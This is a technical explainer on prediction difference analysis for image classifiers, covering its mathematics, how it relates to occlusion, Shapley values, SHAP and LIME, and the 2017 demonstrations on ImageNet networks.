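# Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Image Classifier Decisions

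## How prediction difference analysis works

Prediction difference analysis (PDA) explains a single decision of an image classifier. It simulates removing a small patch of the image, measures how much the classifier's prediction changes, and repeats this across the image until every pixel has a score. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues introduced it for deep neural networks in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (ICLR 2017), building on a more general method from Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko's *Explaining Classifications For Individual Instances* (2008). Some later papers call it PredDiff.

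The classifiers take a grid of pixels and return a probability for each class, with the probabilities adding up to 1. Much of the research uses networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million training photographs in 1000 classes. Such a network might return 0.9 for "tabby cat" and 0.06 for "tiger cat", with the remaining 0.04 spread over the other 998 classes. The network first computes an unbounded score for each class. The last step, the softmax, turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentials.

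The list contains a prediction but no reason for it. An attribution method is meant to explain the prediction by giving each input feature (here, each pixel) a number that expresses its contribution. Plotted as an image, these numbers form a saliency map. In PDA's maps, red marks evidence for a class and blue marks evidence against it.

### Gradients and grey squares

PDA had two well-known predecessors. The first, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), started with a linear classifier, whose score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the weights show which pixels matter. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but a linear function approximates it near a given image. The weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels, and a single backward pass through the network computes all of them. Simonyan and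 colleagues took the absolute value of each derivative, kept the largest of the three colour channels at each pixel, and plotted the result.

This gradient saliency map shows which pixels need the least change to shift the score the most, and it takes very little compute. But a derivative describes the effect of making a pixel slightly brighter or darker, which may be largely unrelated to the effect of removing the dog's face from the picture. Taking absolute values also removes the distinction between evidence for and against a class.

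In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) hid parts of a photograph by sliding a grey square across it, and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowers the probability of "Pomeranian" and makes "tennis ball" the most probable label. This procedure, called occlusion, is the method most similar to PDA, and Zintgraf and colleagues present PDA as a more rigorous version of it.

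More rigour is needed because filling a region with a fixed value, such as grey, can add information as well as remove it, a point that the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) makes in general terms. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), blacking out 75 patches of 16 × 16 pixels pushed a standard network, ResNet-50, towards "crossword" and "jigsaw puzzle", classes associated with black squares but unrelated to what was still visible. The colour of the mask matters too. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) reports that under black masks a network often mistook the prairie grouse for a black grouse. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a brain scan that a classifier correctly labels "tumor". Masking irrelevant parts of the scan changes the label to "healthy", even though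 the tumor is still visible.

These experiments hide much more of the image than one small occluding square does. Seventy-five such patches cover 38% of a 224 × 224 pixel image, the usual input size. The harm also depends on training, since networks trained on images with grey patches handle them well. The crossword result is therefore not a measure of the typical error of an occlusion map. Still, when a grey square over the dog's face lowers the probability, the map can't separate the effect of losing the face from the effect of adding the square. One remedy that Sridhar and colleagues list, and the one PDA uses, is to average the classifier's output over many plausible replacements for the missing part, though they add that such replacements can introduce artifacts of their own.

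### The 2008 method

Let x be an input, c a class, and xᵢ one feature of x. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko compared p(c | x), the classifier's prediction when every feature is known, with p(c | x∖i), its prediction when every feature except xᵢ is known. A large difference means that the feature mattered to this prediction. The feature is evidence for c if the classifier becomes less confident in c without it, and evidence against c if the classifier becomes more confident.

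The awkward part is getting hold of p(c | x∖i), because most classifiers need a value in every slot. One could mark the feature as missing, but few classifiers accept that. One could retrain the classifier without the feature. For a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels this would take some 50,000 rounds of training, and each would produce a different classifier from the one whose decision needs explaining. What remains is to keep the classifier as it is and average its predictions over the values that the feature could have had, which statisticians call marginalizing the feature:

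p(c | x∖i) = Σ p(xᵢ | x∖i) · p(c | x∖i, xᵢ)

The sum runs over all possible values of xᵢ and weights the prediction for each value by that value's probability given the rest of the input. This averages over the missing feature's possible values instead of replacing it with a single one, such as grey.

The weights are hard to estimate when there are many features, because p(xᵢ | x∖i) depends on all the other features. The 2008 method therefore replaces p(xᵢ | x∖i) with p(xᵢ), the frequency of the value in the data, which treats the feature as independent of the others. This makes the calculation simple for a feature with few possible values. For numerical features, *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction* (Robnik-Šikonja, 2018), which calls the method EXPLAIN, describes dividing the range into intervals and using each interval's midpoint as a replacement value, weighted by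 the interval's probability.

There are three ways to express the gap between the predictions:

- The difference of probabilities is p(c | x) − p(c | x∖i).
- The information difference is log₂ p(c | x) − log₂ p(c | x∖i), in bits.
- The weight of evidence is log₂ odds(c | x) − log₂ odds(c | x∖i), also in bits, where the odds are p / (1 − p).

The three measures can rank the same changes differently. Suppose removing a feature lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.90 for one input and from 0.55 to 0.46 for another. The difference of probabilities is 0.09 in both cases. The weight of evidence is 3.46 bits in the first case and 0.52 in the second, because the odds fall from 99 to 9 in the first and only from 1.22 to 0.85 in the second. The information difference reverses the order, with 0.14 bits in the first case and 0.26 in the second. Zintgraf and colleagues adopted the weight of evidence,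 so their maps are most sensitive to changes in probabilities near 0 or 1.

The weight of evidence has no finite value when a probability is 1, because the odds are then infinite. The Laplace correction avoids this by replacing each probability p with (pN + 1) / (N + K), where N is the number of training examples and K is the number of classes. This treats the training data as if it had one extra example of each class.

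A made-up example illustrates the method. It has four features, A1 to A4, each either 0 or 1. The class C is 1 when A1 is 1 and A2 equals A3, and 0 otherwise, so A4 is irrelevant. The 16 possible combinations of values make up the training data, and the classifier has learned the rule perfectly. The input to explain is x = (1, 0, 0, 1), for which the classifier gives C = 1 a probability of 1.

To hide A1, the method averages the prediction over A1's two values, 0 and 1, which each occur in half of the data. The prediction is 1 when A1 = 1 and 0 when A1 = 0, so the average is 0.5 and the difference of probabilities is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. For the weight of evidence, the Laplace correction with N = 16 and K = 2 changes the original probability from 1 to 17/18, which has odds of 17. It leaves 0.5 unchanged, which has odds of 1. The score is therefore log₂ 17 − log₂ 1 = 4.09 bits. Hiding A2 or A3 gives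 the same result, because changing either one to 1 would break the match between them. Hiding A4 doesn't change the prediction, so A4 scores 0.

This is the ranking one would want, though for some other inputs to the same rule every feature scores zero. The score of 4.09 bits also warrants some caution, because it comes almost entirely from the correction. With 1,000 training examples instead of 16, the same rule and input would give 9.97 bits. When a classifier is close to certain, the size of a score therefore depends on the number of training examples, N, as well as on the feature, so it is safer to compare scores within one map than between classifiers trained on different amounts of data.

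### What changed in 2017

The 2008 method suits images poorly because it hides one feature at a time and treats the features as independent. Zintgraf and colleagues changed both and also extended the method to a network's hidden layers. All three changes had already appeared in a preprint, *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (Zintgraf, Cohen and Welling, 2016), which is now marked as outdated with a pointer to the conference version.

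Independence is a poor assumption for pixels. The 2016 preprint gives the example of a clear blue sky, where a red pixel is very unlikely even if red is common in photographs generally. Marginal sampling could still put a red pixel there, because it draws replacement values without regard to the rest of the image. In the 2017 experiments, marginal sampling meant pasting in a patch from the same location in another photograph. (In *DeepVis PredDiff*, Zintgraf's code for the method, these patches always come from the first ten images in the data set.) This is only a modest improvement on filling the region with grey, since the patch may not match the image around it.

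Conditional sampling draws pixel values that fit the surroundings. A full model of how each pixel depends on all the others would be intractable, so Zintgraf and colleagues relied on the observations that a pixel depends mostly on its near neighbours and that this dependence is the same everywhere in the image. They therefore needed to model only small patches, and could use patches from anywhere in any photograph as data.

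The model is a multivariate normal distribution, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve. It consists of an average patch and a table of covariances, which measure how strongly each pair of pixels varies together. With the standard settings, the patch to remove is 10 × 10 pixels and sits inside a 14 × 14 patch, leaving a border two pixels wide that contains 96 pixels. A standard formula gives the distribution of the inner 100 pixels conditional on the border. Their expected values shift according to how far the border departs from its own average, and their spread narrows. At the edge of the photograph, a full border doesn't fit on every side, so the inner patch sits off-centre within the larger one.

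The code, *DeepVis PredDiff*, includes some details that the paper leaves out. It fits a separate normal distribution for each colour channel, by default on about 20,000 patches, and clips the samples to the range of values found in the data. Because the channels are separate, the red values in a sample do not depend on the green ones, and the colours of a filled patch can look less natural than its light and shade. A normal distribution fitted to small patches can continue a smooth gradient or a soft edge, but it cannot produce an eye. Zintgraf and colleagues expected that better generative models would improve the results but require considerably more computation.

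With conditional sampling, a pixel scores high only if it matters to the prediction and is hard to guess from its neighbours. Zintgraf and colleagues consider this an advantage because predictable pixels are redundant. But how predictable a pixel is depends on the image, not the classifier. A network might rely heavily on blue sky to recognise airliners, yet a patch of sky would still score close to zero because the samples would replace it with more blue sky.

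The next change is to hide patches of pixels instead of single pixels. Losing one pixel should hardly affect a network that can recognise a cat, so hiding pixels one at a time might reveal very little. There are far too many possible subsets of pixels to test them all, so Zintgraf and colleagues used what they knew about images to choose square patches of k × k neighbouring pixels, taken at every position in the image. A patch includes all three channels in colour images and becomes a cube in three-dimensional scans. Because the patches overlap, each pixel's score is the average of the scores of all the patches that contain it.

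The last change allows the same calculation for units inside the network. Let h be the values of all the units in one layer, and z the value of a unit in some later layer. Hiding unit hᵢ means averaging z over the values that hᵢ might have taken:

g(z | h∖i) = Σ p(hᵢ | h∖i) · z(h∖i, hᵢ)

If h is the image and z a class probability, this is the 2008 formula again. But in general z is not a probability and has no odds, so the weight of evidence does not apply. The activation difference, g(z | h) − g(z | h∖i), replaces it, where g(z | h) is the value of z with nothing hidden. In practice, Zintgraf and colleagues mostly kept the image as the input and let z be a hidden unit, to see which parts of a photograph raise or lower its activity. A convolutional layer consists of feature maps, which are grids of units that apply the same filter at different places. For each map, they computed the scores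 for every unit and then averaged them. The activation difference also works for the class scores before the softmax, where a change in one class's score cannot result from an increase in another's.

### The algorithm and its cost

Zintgraf and colleagues give the procedure as a short algorithm. Its inputs are a classifier, an image x of n × n pixels, a class c, the inner patch size k, the outer patch size l, a model of l × l patches, and the number of samples S.

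1. Create two n × n grids of zeros. One, WE, will collect evidence, and the other, counts, will record how often each pixel has been part of a removed patch.
2. Take a k × k patch w of the image. Make a working copy x′ of the image and set a running sum to zero.
3. Find the l × l patch that contains w.
4. Draw new contents for w from the model, given the pixels around it, and paste them into x′. Run the classifier on x′ and add p(c | x′) to the running sum. Do this S times.
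5. Divide the sum by S. The result is the estimate of p(c | x∖w), the prediction with the patch unknown.
6. Subtract the base-2 log-odds of that estimate from the log-odds of the original prediction. Add the difference to WE at every pixel of w, and add 1 to counts at the same pixels.
7. Go back to step 2 with the next patch, one pixel further along, until every position has had its turn. Then divide WE by counts, pixel by pixel. This is the saliency map.

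Suppose the classifier gives "tabby cat" a probability of 0.9, and the average probability is 0.6 over ten samples that replace the contents of a patch over one ear. The odds fall from 9 to 1.5, a factor of six, so all 100 pixels of the patch receive log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits. The Laplace correction would change this only slightly. Because the averaging in step 5 happens before the logarithm, one unusual sample with a probability near zero lowers the estimate a little but cannot dominate it.

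A pixel's score is the average effect of the patches that contain it, not the effect of that pixel alone, so an ear also affects the scores of meaningless background pixels next to it. When k is 10, a pixel well inside the image belongs to 100 patches but a corner pixel belongs to only one, so scores near the margins of the map rest on less evidence than those in the middle.

The patch has (n − k + 1) possible positions along each side of the image, and the classifier runs S times for each placement in the image. The total is S(n − k + 1)² runs, plus one for the original image. For n = 224, k = 10 and S = 10, the patches alone require 10 × 215² = 462,250 runs to explain one prediction, while gradient saliency needs a single backward pass.

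Smaller patches would hardly change the number of network evaluations, since the window moves one pixel at a time whatever its size. With k = 1, the number is 501,760. The number of samples per patch matters much more. The 2016 preprint used 20, which doubles the total, and the conference paper reduced this to ten after more samples made no significant difference. Using patches that don't overlap, an option in *DeepVis PredDiff*, would cut the total to around 5,000, but the resulting map would be made of 10 × 10 blocks. With overlapping patches, explaining one photograph took Zintgraf and colleagues between 20 and 70 minutes on average, depending on the network.

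## What the mathematics implies, and how the method relates to others

A high PDA score is easier to interpret than a low one. If hiding a patch changes the prediction a lot, the classifier must depend on that patch. If hiding it changes almost nothing, the classifier may not use the patch, the surrounding pixels may reveal what was in it, or another part of the image may be enough for the same prediction. Small examples with exact answers show how this happens.

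### Predictable pixels

For example, an image might have two pixels, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, that agree 99% of the time. The classifier uses only the first pixel and gives the class a probability of 0.9 if that pixel is 1 and 0.1 if it is 0. For the input (1, 1), the prediction is therefore 0.9 and the odds are 9.

Marginal sampling replaces the first pixel with 0 or 1 equally often, whatever the second pixel is. The average prediction is then 0.5, so the odds are 1 and the weight of evidence is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits (without the Laplace correction). Conditional sampling uses the fact that the second pixel is 1, so 99% of its replacements are also 1. The average prediction is then 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.892, and the odds are 8.26. The score falls to 0.12 bits, even though the classifier is the same and its output still depends entirely on the first pixel.

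The second pixel scores 0 under both kinds of sampling, because changing it never changes the output. Hiding both pixels together brings the score back to 3.17 bits, because nothing is left to guess the first one from.

At (1, 1) the first pixel is easy to predict from the second, so it loses most of its score, as Zintgraf and colleagues intended. At the rare input (1, 0) its score rises instead. The second pixel makes 0 the likely value for the first, so the average prediction drops to 0.108 and the first pixel scores 6.22 bits, about twice its marginal score. A conditional score therefore measures what a pixel's actual value adds to what the rest of the image already implies.

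It also follows that a larger patch removes more evidence and makes its pixels harder to predict, because it removes neighbouring pixels that helped predict them.

### Redundant evidence

Saturation produces low scores even when no feature helps to predict another. Let f = X OR Y, where X and Y are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. At (1, 1) the output is 1. If X is hidden, the output is still 1 whatever value X takes, because Y = 1, so X scores 0. Y scores 0 for the same reason. Hiding both features lowers the average output by 1/4, to 3/4, because three of the four combinations give 1. Conditional and marginal sampling give the same results here because the features are independent.

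Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, illustrated a weakness of the 2008 method with the expression "1 OR 1". The result is still certain when either value is masked, so a method that masks one value at a time would wrongly score both as irrelevant. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko had themselves acknowledged this weakness in 2008. The same weakness explains the all-zero scores that can occur with the made-up rule in which C is 1 when A1 is 1 and A2 equals A3. At (0, 0, 1, 0) both requirements fail, and changing any single feature fixes at most one of them, so C stays 0.

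The same problem would arise in an image classifier if either of a cat's ears were enough for it to predict "tabby cat". Hiding patches instead of single pixels helps only when one patch covers every feature that is enough on its own. A 10 × 10 patch might cover two neighbouring whiskers but is unlikely to cover both ears.

In *PredDiff*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2021) reply that the paradox disappears once interactions are included. They define the joint effect of two features as the change from hiding both, minus the changes from hiding each one alone. For the OR function at (1, 1), this is 1/4 − 0 − 0 = 1/4. They also define a "shielded" effect, the effect of X when Y is already unknown. This gives X and Y 1/4 each, and a joint term of −1/4 brings the total back to 1/4.

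The reply is mathematically correct, but X and Y still score 0 in the single-feature map. The missing 1/4 belongs to a pair of features, and a saliency map can't show it because it has only one number per pixel. The shielded effects do give a number for each feature, but someone first has to decide which other features to treat as unknown.

A 224 × 224 image also has more than a billion pairs of 10 × 10 patches, because each patch can be in 46,225 positions. Blücher and colleagues reduce the number of pairs by dividing the image into superpixels (irregular regions of similar pixels) and computing joint effects only with a few reference regions. For handwritten digits, they used about 50 superpixels and took the one with the highest single score as the reference. The results look sensible. In a picture of a 5, for example, the white gap in the digit interacts strongly with the corner that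 encloses it.

Measuring joint effects with a high-scoring reference feature is a poor way to look for saturation. In the OR example, the two features that matter both score 0, so neither would be chosen as the reference. In five randomly selected bird photographs, the strongest interactions were between superpixels with high single scores, and interactions with random reference superpixels were typically small. However, with only three random references per photograph, the search could easily have missed a redundant pair. Joint effects can confirm a suspicion that two ears are interchangeable, but the map gives no reason to test the ears.

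### The link to Shapley values

Štrumbelj and Kononenko's own solution was to hide features in every possible combination. This leads to the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among players. Here the players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. Let v(S) be the average prediction when only the features in the set S are known. With M features, the Shapley value of feature i is

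φᵢ = Σ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. This equals the average contribution of the feature over all orders in which one could reveal the features. In the OR example, revealing X first raises the average from 3/4 to 1, a contribution of 1/4. Revealing X after Y adds nothing. The Shapley value of X is therefore 1/8, as is that of Y, and the two add up to 1/4.

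Blücher and colleagues point out that PDA on a raw output is a single term of this sum, the one in which S contains all the other features. The same holds for the weight of evidence if v(S) is the log-odds of the average prediction. That term has a weight of 1/M in the Shapley value, which is 50% with two features but only 2% with 50 superpixels.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms, and PDA satisfies most of them. A feature that doesn't affect the classifier's output scores 0. Two features with interchangeable roles and equal values get the same score if they are also interchangeable in the data. If a model is the sum of two others, its raw scores are the sums of theirs, though this doesn't hold for scores that use logarithms.

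The axiom that PDA gives up is efficiency, also called completeness, which requires the scores to add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. PDA's total can be too low, as with OR, or too high, as with AND:

| Function at (1, 1) | Hiding X | Hiding Y | Hiding both | Joint effect | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X OR Y | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
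| X AND Y | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 3/8 |

PDA counts the two features' shared contribution twice when both are necessary (AND) and not at all when either is sufficient (OR). The scores do add up for a linear model with independent features. Each score is then the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average, which is also its Shapley value. For other models, adding the joint effects of every pair, every triple and so on restores the total, but the number of terms grows as 2ᴹ for M features. A PDA map therefore doesn't divide the prediction into shares, and the total amount of red in it has no fixed meaning.

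In return, PDA needs much less computation. For 50 superpixels, it requires v(S) for only 50 sets besides the original prediction. Exact Shapley values would require it for 2⁵⁰ sets, about a million billion, so in practice one has to estimate them from a sample of sets. Blücher and colleagues compared the two methods on 50 handwritten digits. PDA maps were close to their own high-precision versions after about 50 classifier runs per score, while Shapley maps were still noisy after 600. This comparison measures how quickly each method's maps stabilize, not whether they are correct.

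They also tested whether each method could pick out the ten features, from 25 moderately correlated ones, that determined the output through a sum of squares and products. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, PDA scored 0.915 with ten runs per score, compared with 0.567 for sampled Shapley values. With 600 runs, the scores were 0.925 and 0.801. PDA was also better at finding the interacting pairs, scoring 0.717 to 0.564 with 600 runs. But squares and products suit PDA well, and the test contained nothing like an OR, so it has little bearing on the criticism from 2010.

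PDA also has the advantage of leaving most of the image intact. A typical set S in the Shapley calculation leaves about half of the features unknown, and half a photograph is much harder to fill in convincingly than one patch.

### Conditional or marginal removal

Researchers disagree about whether replacement values should fit the rest of the input, mostly in connection with Shapley values. The two-pixel classifier shows what is at stake. This table gives the scores at (1, 1) as differences of probabilities:

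| Method | First pixel (used) | Second pixel (ignored) |
|---|---|---|
| PDA, marginal | 0.400 | 0 |
| PDA, conditional | 0.008 | 0 |
| Shapley value, marginal | 0.400 | 0 |
| Shapley value, conditional | 0.204 | 0.196 |

The conditional Shapley value gives almost half of the credit to a pixel that the classifier ignores. Knowing only that the second pixel is 1 raises the average prediction from 0.5 to 0.892, because the first pixel is then very likely to be 1. This doesn't break the axiom about irrelevant players, because that axiom applies to v, not to the classifier, and the second pixel changes v.

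Critics of conditional removal consider this a serious fault. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) illustrates their objection with the function f(X₁, X₂) = X₁, for which marginal removal always gives X₂ a value of zero. Defenders answer that conditional values describe how the model depends on the information in a feature, whether or not the feature appears in the formula. Marginal removal is also easier in practice. *InstaSHAP* (2025) notes that both marginal removal and filling in a fixed value work directly on an existing model.

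The main objection to marginal removal is that it creates inputs that could not occur. *shapr* (2025), which presents a software package for conditional Shapley values, argues that a model's output on such inputs has little practical relevance. Such inputs also make deception possible, because a dishonest developer could build a model that behaves differently on them than on real inputs. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, argue that only conditional removal is consistent with the standard axioms of probability.

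In PDA, a pixel the classifier ignores scores 0 under both conditional and marginal sampling, so the usual complaint about conditional removal does not apply. However, a pixel the classifier does use can lose nearly all of its score under conditional sampling. Blücher and colleagues count this in PDA's favour. When features are perfectly correlated, conditional PDA scores shrink to zero while Shapley values spread the credit evenly, so any nonzero PDA score must come from the model itself. That is a good reason to trust high scores, but someone checking whether a classifier relies on a watermark needs to trust low scores too. A watermark with a regular pattern could be easy to predict from its own edges, in which case marginal sampling would be the safer check.

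Recent work on Shapley values includes *RelShap* (2026), which considers a linear model in which a root feature X₁ determines a derived feature X₂. Accounting for this dependency moves half of X₂'s marginal credit to X₁. Conditional PDA would also reduce X₂'s credit, to exactly 0 because X₁ determines X₂, but it would not transfer any of that credit to X₁.

Estimation is also difficult. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), no earlier method had combined conditional removal with valid large-sample confidence intervals for feature importance across a whole population. This is hard because it requires conditional distributions for arbitrary sets of features. PDA needs only one such distribution per patch, which is a far smaller task. Blücher and colleagues put error bars on PDA scores by resampling the replacement values, but those bars reflect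 only the limited number of samples. If the model of the pixels is wrong, the error bars can be narrow and still miss the correct score.

### Which difference to measure

Researchers also disagree about how to compare the predictions with and without a feature. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko recommended the weight of evidence, which compares log-odds. Blücher and colleagues defend the information difference, which compares log-probabilities.

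Their argument starts from two features, y and z, that are independent of each other within every class. Such features do not interact, so a good measure should give them a joint effect of zero. Bayes' rule gives

p(c | y, z) = [p(c | y) · p(c | z) / p(c)] · [p(y) · p(z) / p(y, z)]

The contributions of y and z multiply, so their logarithms add. Blücher and colleagues show that the joint effect is then zero for log-probabilities, provided the replacements for y and z are drawn independently of each other. It is generally not zero for plain probabilities or log-odds.

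The argument is weaker when there are only two classes. The odds are then the ratio of the two class probabilities, so p(y, z) cancels out, and log-odds add exactly if the replacements follow the true conditional distribution. This exact addition no longer holds with ImageNet's 1000 classes, because features that are independent within each class need not be independent in the mixture of the other 999. In any case, the argument is about joint effects, so it gives no reason to think that a map of single scores in weight of evidence is wrong.

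Blücher and colleagues also require a calibrated classifier, meaning that about 80% of the images to which it gives a probability of 0.8 belong to the class. Without calibration, the average over replacements is not the probability of the class given the remaining pixels. Their remedy is temperature scaling, which multiplies all the scores before the softmax by one constant. They describe calibration, rather than a modified method such as Contextual PDA, as the natural way to deal with saturation. Calibration helps when a real change in the scores has almost disappeared because the probability is close to 1, but it cannot help in the OR example, where the output does not change at all.

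### PDA among other attribution methods

Covert and colleagues classify 26 methods in one framework by how each removes features, which model behaviour it explains, and how it summarizes the results. Two of the best known are SHAP and LIME. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, computes Shapley values for the features of a single prediction. LIME hides many random combinations of regions, records the prediction each time, fits a linear model to the results, and uses that model's weights as the scores.

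| Method | How it removes features | How it summarizes the results |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Inserts a fixed value | Removes one region at a time |
| PDA | Averages over conditional samples | Removes one region at a time |
| SHAP | Averages over conditional or marginal samples | Computes Shapley values |
| LIME for images | Inserts a fixed value, such as grey | Fits a linear model |

All four explain the prediction for one input. PDA therefore differs from occlusion only in how it removes features, and from conditional SHAP only in how it summarizes the results. SHAP's software uses marginal samples by default, so PDA also differs from that version in how it removes features. The three choices are independent, and Covert and colleagues combined them to create more than 60 new methods. They class PDA as conditional, but note that it only approximates conditional removal because it uses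 just the pixels bordering the patch.

The summary step determines how a method handles saturation. If LIME's fixed value is 0, the four combinations in the OR example give outputs of 1, 1, 1 and 0, and an unweighted linear fit gives X and Y a weight of 1/2 each. Occlusion, like PDA, gives both 0. Better replacement values cannot solve this problem for a method that hides one region at a time.

Gradient methods fall outside the framework because they measure the effect of a tiny change without removing any features. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, connect them to the other methods through functional ANOVA, a statistical technique that writes a model as a constant plus the effects of single features, pairs, triples and so on. Like PDA, a derivative with respect to a feature drops every term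 that doesn't contain the feature, but it measures the slope of the remaining effects rather than their size.

The same framework separates three ways of measuring a feature's influence. A pure effect is the change from revealing the feature when nothing else is known. A full effect is the change from hiding it when everything else is known. A partial effect is the Shapley value, which divides each interaction equally among the features involved. PDA and occlusion both measure full effects, but PDA uses conditional removal while occlusion uses a fixed replacement.

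Suppose a model's output is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, where the features are independent and have an average of 0. At (1, 1, 1), the pure effect of x₁ is 1, its Shapley value is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 1.83, and its full effect is 3. The full effects of the three features add up to 8, but the output is 5.

Fumagalli and colleagues then tested how correlation changes these effects. They used a similar function, 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, and added a fourth feature that the function does not use. At a correlation of 0.9 between all the features, the conditional pure effects were equally high for all four, including the irrelevant one. The conditional full effects were small, because the hidden feature's value could largely be predicted from the other three. For the exact function at (1, 1, 1, 1), the full effect of x₁ falls from 4 without correlation to 0.14 at a correlation of 0.9, while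 that of the irrelevant feature stays at 0.

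## What the 2017 demonstrations on photographs and brain scans show

Zintgraf and colleagues demonstrated PDA on ordinary photographs and on brain scans, and drew their conclusions by looking at the maps. For the photographs they used three publicly available ImageNet networks: AlexNet, GoogLeNet and the 16-layer VGG network (VGG-16). They used the standard settings of ten samples, k = 10 and l = 14.

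### Sampling, window size and hidden units

Zintgraf and colleagues mapped GoogLeNet's correct classifications of an ostrich photograph and a saxophone photograph, using both marginal and conditional sampling. The conditional maps concentrate more around the object. The marginal map of the saxophone also gives high scores to pixels that are easy to predict from their neighbours. The same tendency appeared throughout the experiments, so they used conditional sampling for all the remaining photograph maps.

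Conditional sampling inherently gives predictable pixels lower scores, so these images confirm that the calculation works as intended, but they don't show which map is more accurate. A map concentrated around the saxophone is more accurate only if GoogLeNet ignores the surroundings, and the comparison includes no independent evidence that it does.

The next demonstration varied the window size on AlexNet. Zintgraf and colleagues had expected hiding a single pixel to have no effect, but it had a measurable one. The signs in the single-pixel map were hard to interpret. Larger windows gave smoother, more readable maps, but very large ones gave blurry maps. A 10 × 10 window was a compromise.

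In the 2016 preprint, Zintgraf and colleagues also plotted the top 5% of pixels by absolute score. Gradient saliency mostly selected pixels on the object, while single-pixel PDA selected its outline. Conditional sampling may partly explain this, because edge pixels are harder to predict from their neighbours than pixels in smooth areas. The outline could therefore reflect the edges in the photograph as much as the classifier's behaviour.

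Zintgraf and colleagues mapped which parts of a tabby cat photograph raised or lowered the activity of feature maps in GoogLeNet's hidden layers. The first layer responded to simple patterns such as edges, and a middle layer to larger features such as parts of the cat's face. In the last convolutional layer, only a few feature maps were active. Comparing the same feature map across several photographs suggested that one in the middle layer responded mostly to animals' eyes and another mostly to the background. These labels are hypotheses based on a handful of images. Testing the eye label would require checking whether that feature map also responds to buttons, wheels and other round, dark things.

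### Elephants before and after the softmax

PDA can explain either a class's probability or the raw score that goes into the softmax. Each probability depends on every class's score, because the softmax divides by a sum over all the classes. If hiding a patch lowers a class's probability, either that class's score has fallen or another class's score has risen.

Zintgraf and colleagues illustrated the difference with a photograph for which AlexNet's three most likely classes were all kinds of elephant. The maps of the raw scores look similar because the same features identify every elephant. The maps of the probabilities look quite different and show that the ears separate the three classes.

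A made-up example shows how this happens. Suppose the three elephant classes have scores of 12, 11 and 10, and the other classes are negligible. The trunk adds 3 to all three scores, while the ears add 2 to the first score only. Hiding the trunk lowers each raw score by 3, so the trunk is red in all three raw-score maps. But hiding it doesn't change the probabilities, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the softmax unchanged, as Lerma and Lucas show in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023). The ears score 2.89 bits for the first class and −2.07 bits for the second, even though the second class's raw score doesn't depend on the ears.

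Gradient methods show the same contrast. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) applies Grad-CAM to a photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer dog. Grad-CAM uses gradients to weight the feature maps of a late layer. The map of the raw "tiger cat" score also highlights the boxer, while the map of the probability does not.

Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) compared raw-score and probability maps in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, using photographs of birds in which the second most likely species had a probability above 10%. They kept only the regions that Grad-CAM marked as evidence for the second species and blurred the rest. That species' share of the top two probabilities rose from 0.288 to 0.461 with raw-score maps, and to 0.759 with probability maps. Probability maps were much better at finding what separates two similar classes, at least for Grad-CAM.

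Their probability maps for the top two species were also nearly complementary. PDA maps are exactly complementary when only two classes have nonzero probability. The odds of one class are then the reciprocal of the other's, with or without the patch, so the second map is the first with its colours swapped.

### The cockatoo, the balloon and the golf ball

The 2017 paper opens with a photograph that GoogLeNet labels "cockatoo". An overlay marks evidence for that label in red and evidence against it in blue. The bird's facial features are red, and parts of its body are blue. Zintgraf and colleagues suggest that the blue parts are most likely evidence for the second-highest-scoring class, white wolf, which is plausible because white feathers can look like white fur.

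The map shows only that GoogLeNet became more confident in "cockatoo" when sampled pixels replaced patches of the body. The body would be blue if it raised the score for white wolf or some other class, or if it lowered the score for cockatoo directly.

The obvious way to check this reading is to make a map for white wolf, which would need no extra classifier runs because each run already returns the probabilities of all 1000 classes. A probability map would not be informative if cockatoo and white wolf hold nearly all the probability, because it would be the cockatoo map with its colours swapped and would appear to confirm the reading whatever the cause.

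A map of the raw white wolf score is more informative, but that score might fall only because all 1000 scores fall by the same amount, which doesn't change any prediction. Subtracting the average of all 1000 scores removes this shared change. If hiding the body lowers the white wolf score relative to that average, the body is evidence for white wolf.

In VGG-16's map for a photograph of a hot-air balloon, the basket is far more important than any other part of the image. The second most likely class was "parachute", and Zintgraf and colleagues presume that the network had learned to tell the two apart by detecting a square basket instead of a person. The map shows that VGG-16's confidence in "balloon" depends heavily on the basket, but it would look the same if the basket raised the balloon score and had no effect on the parachute score.

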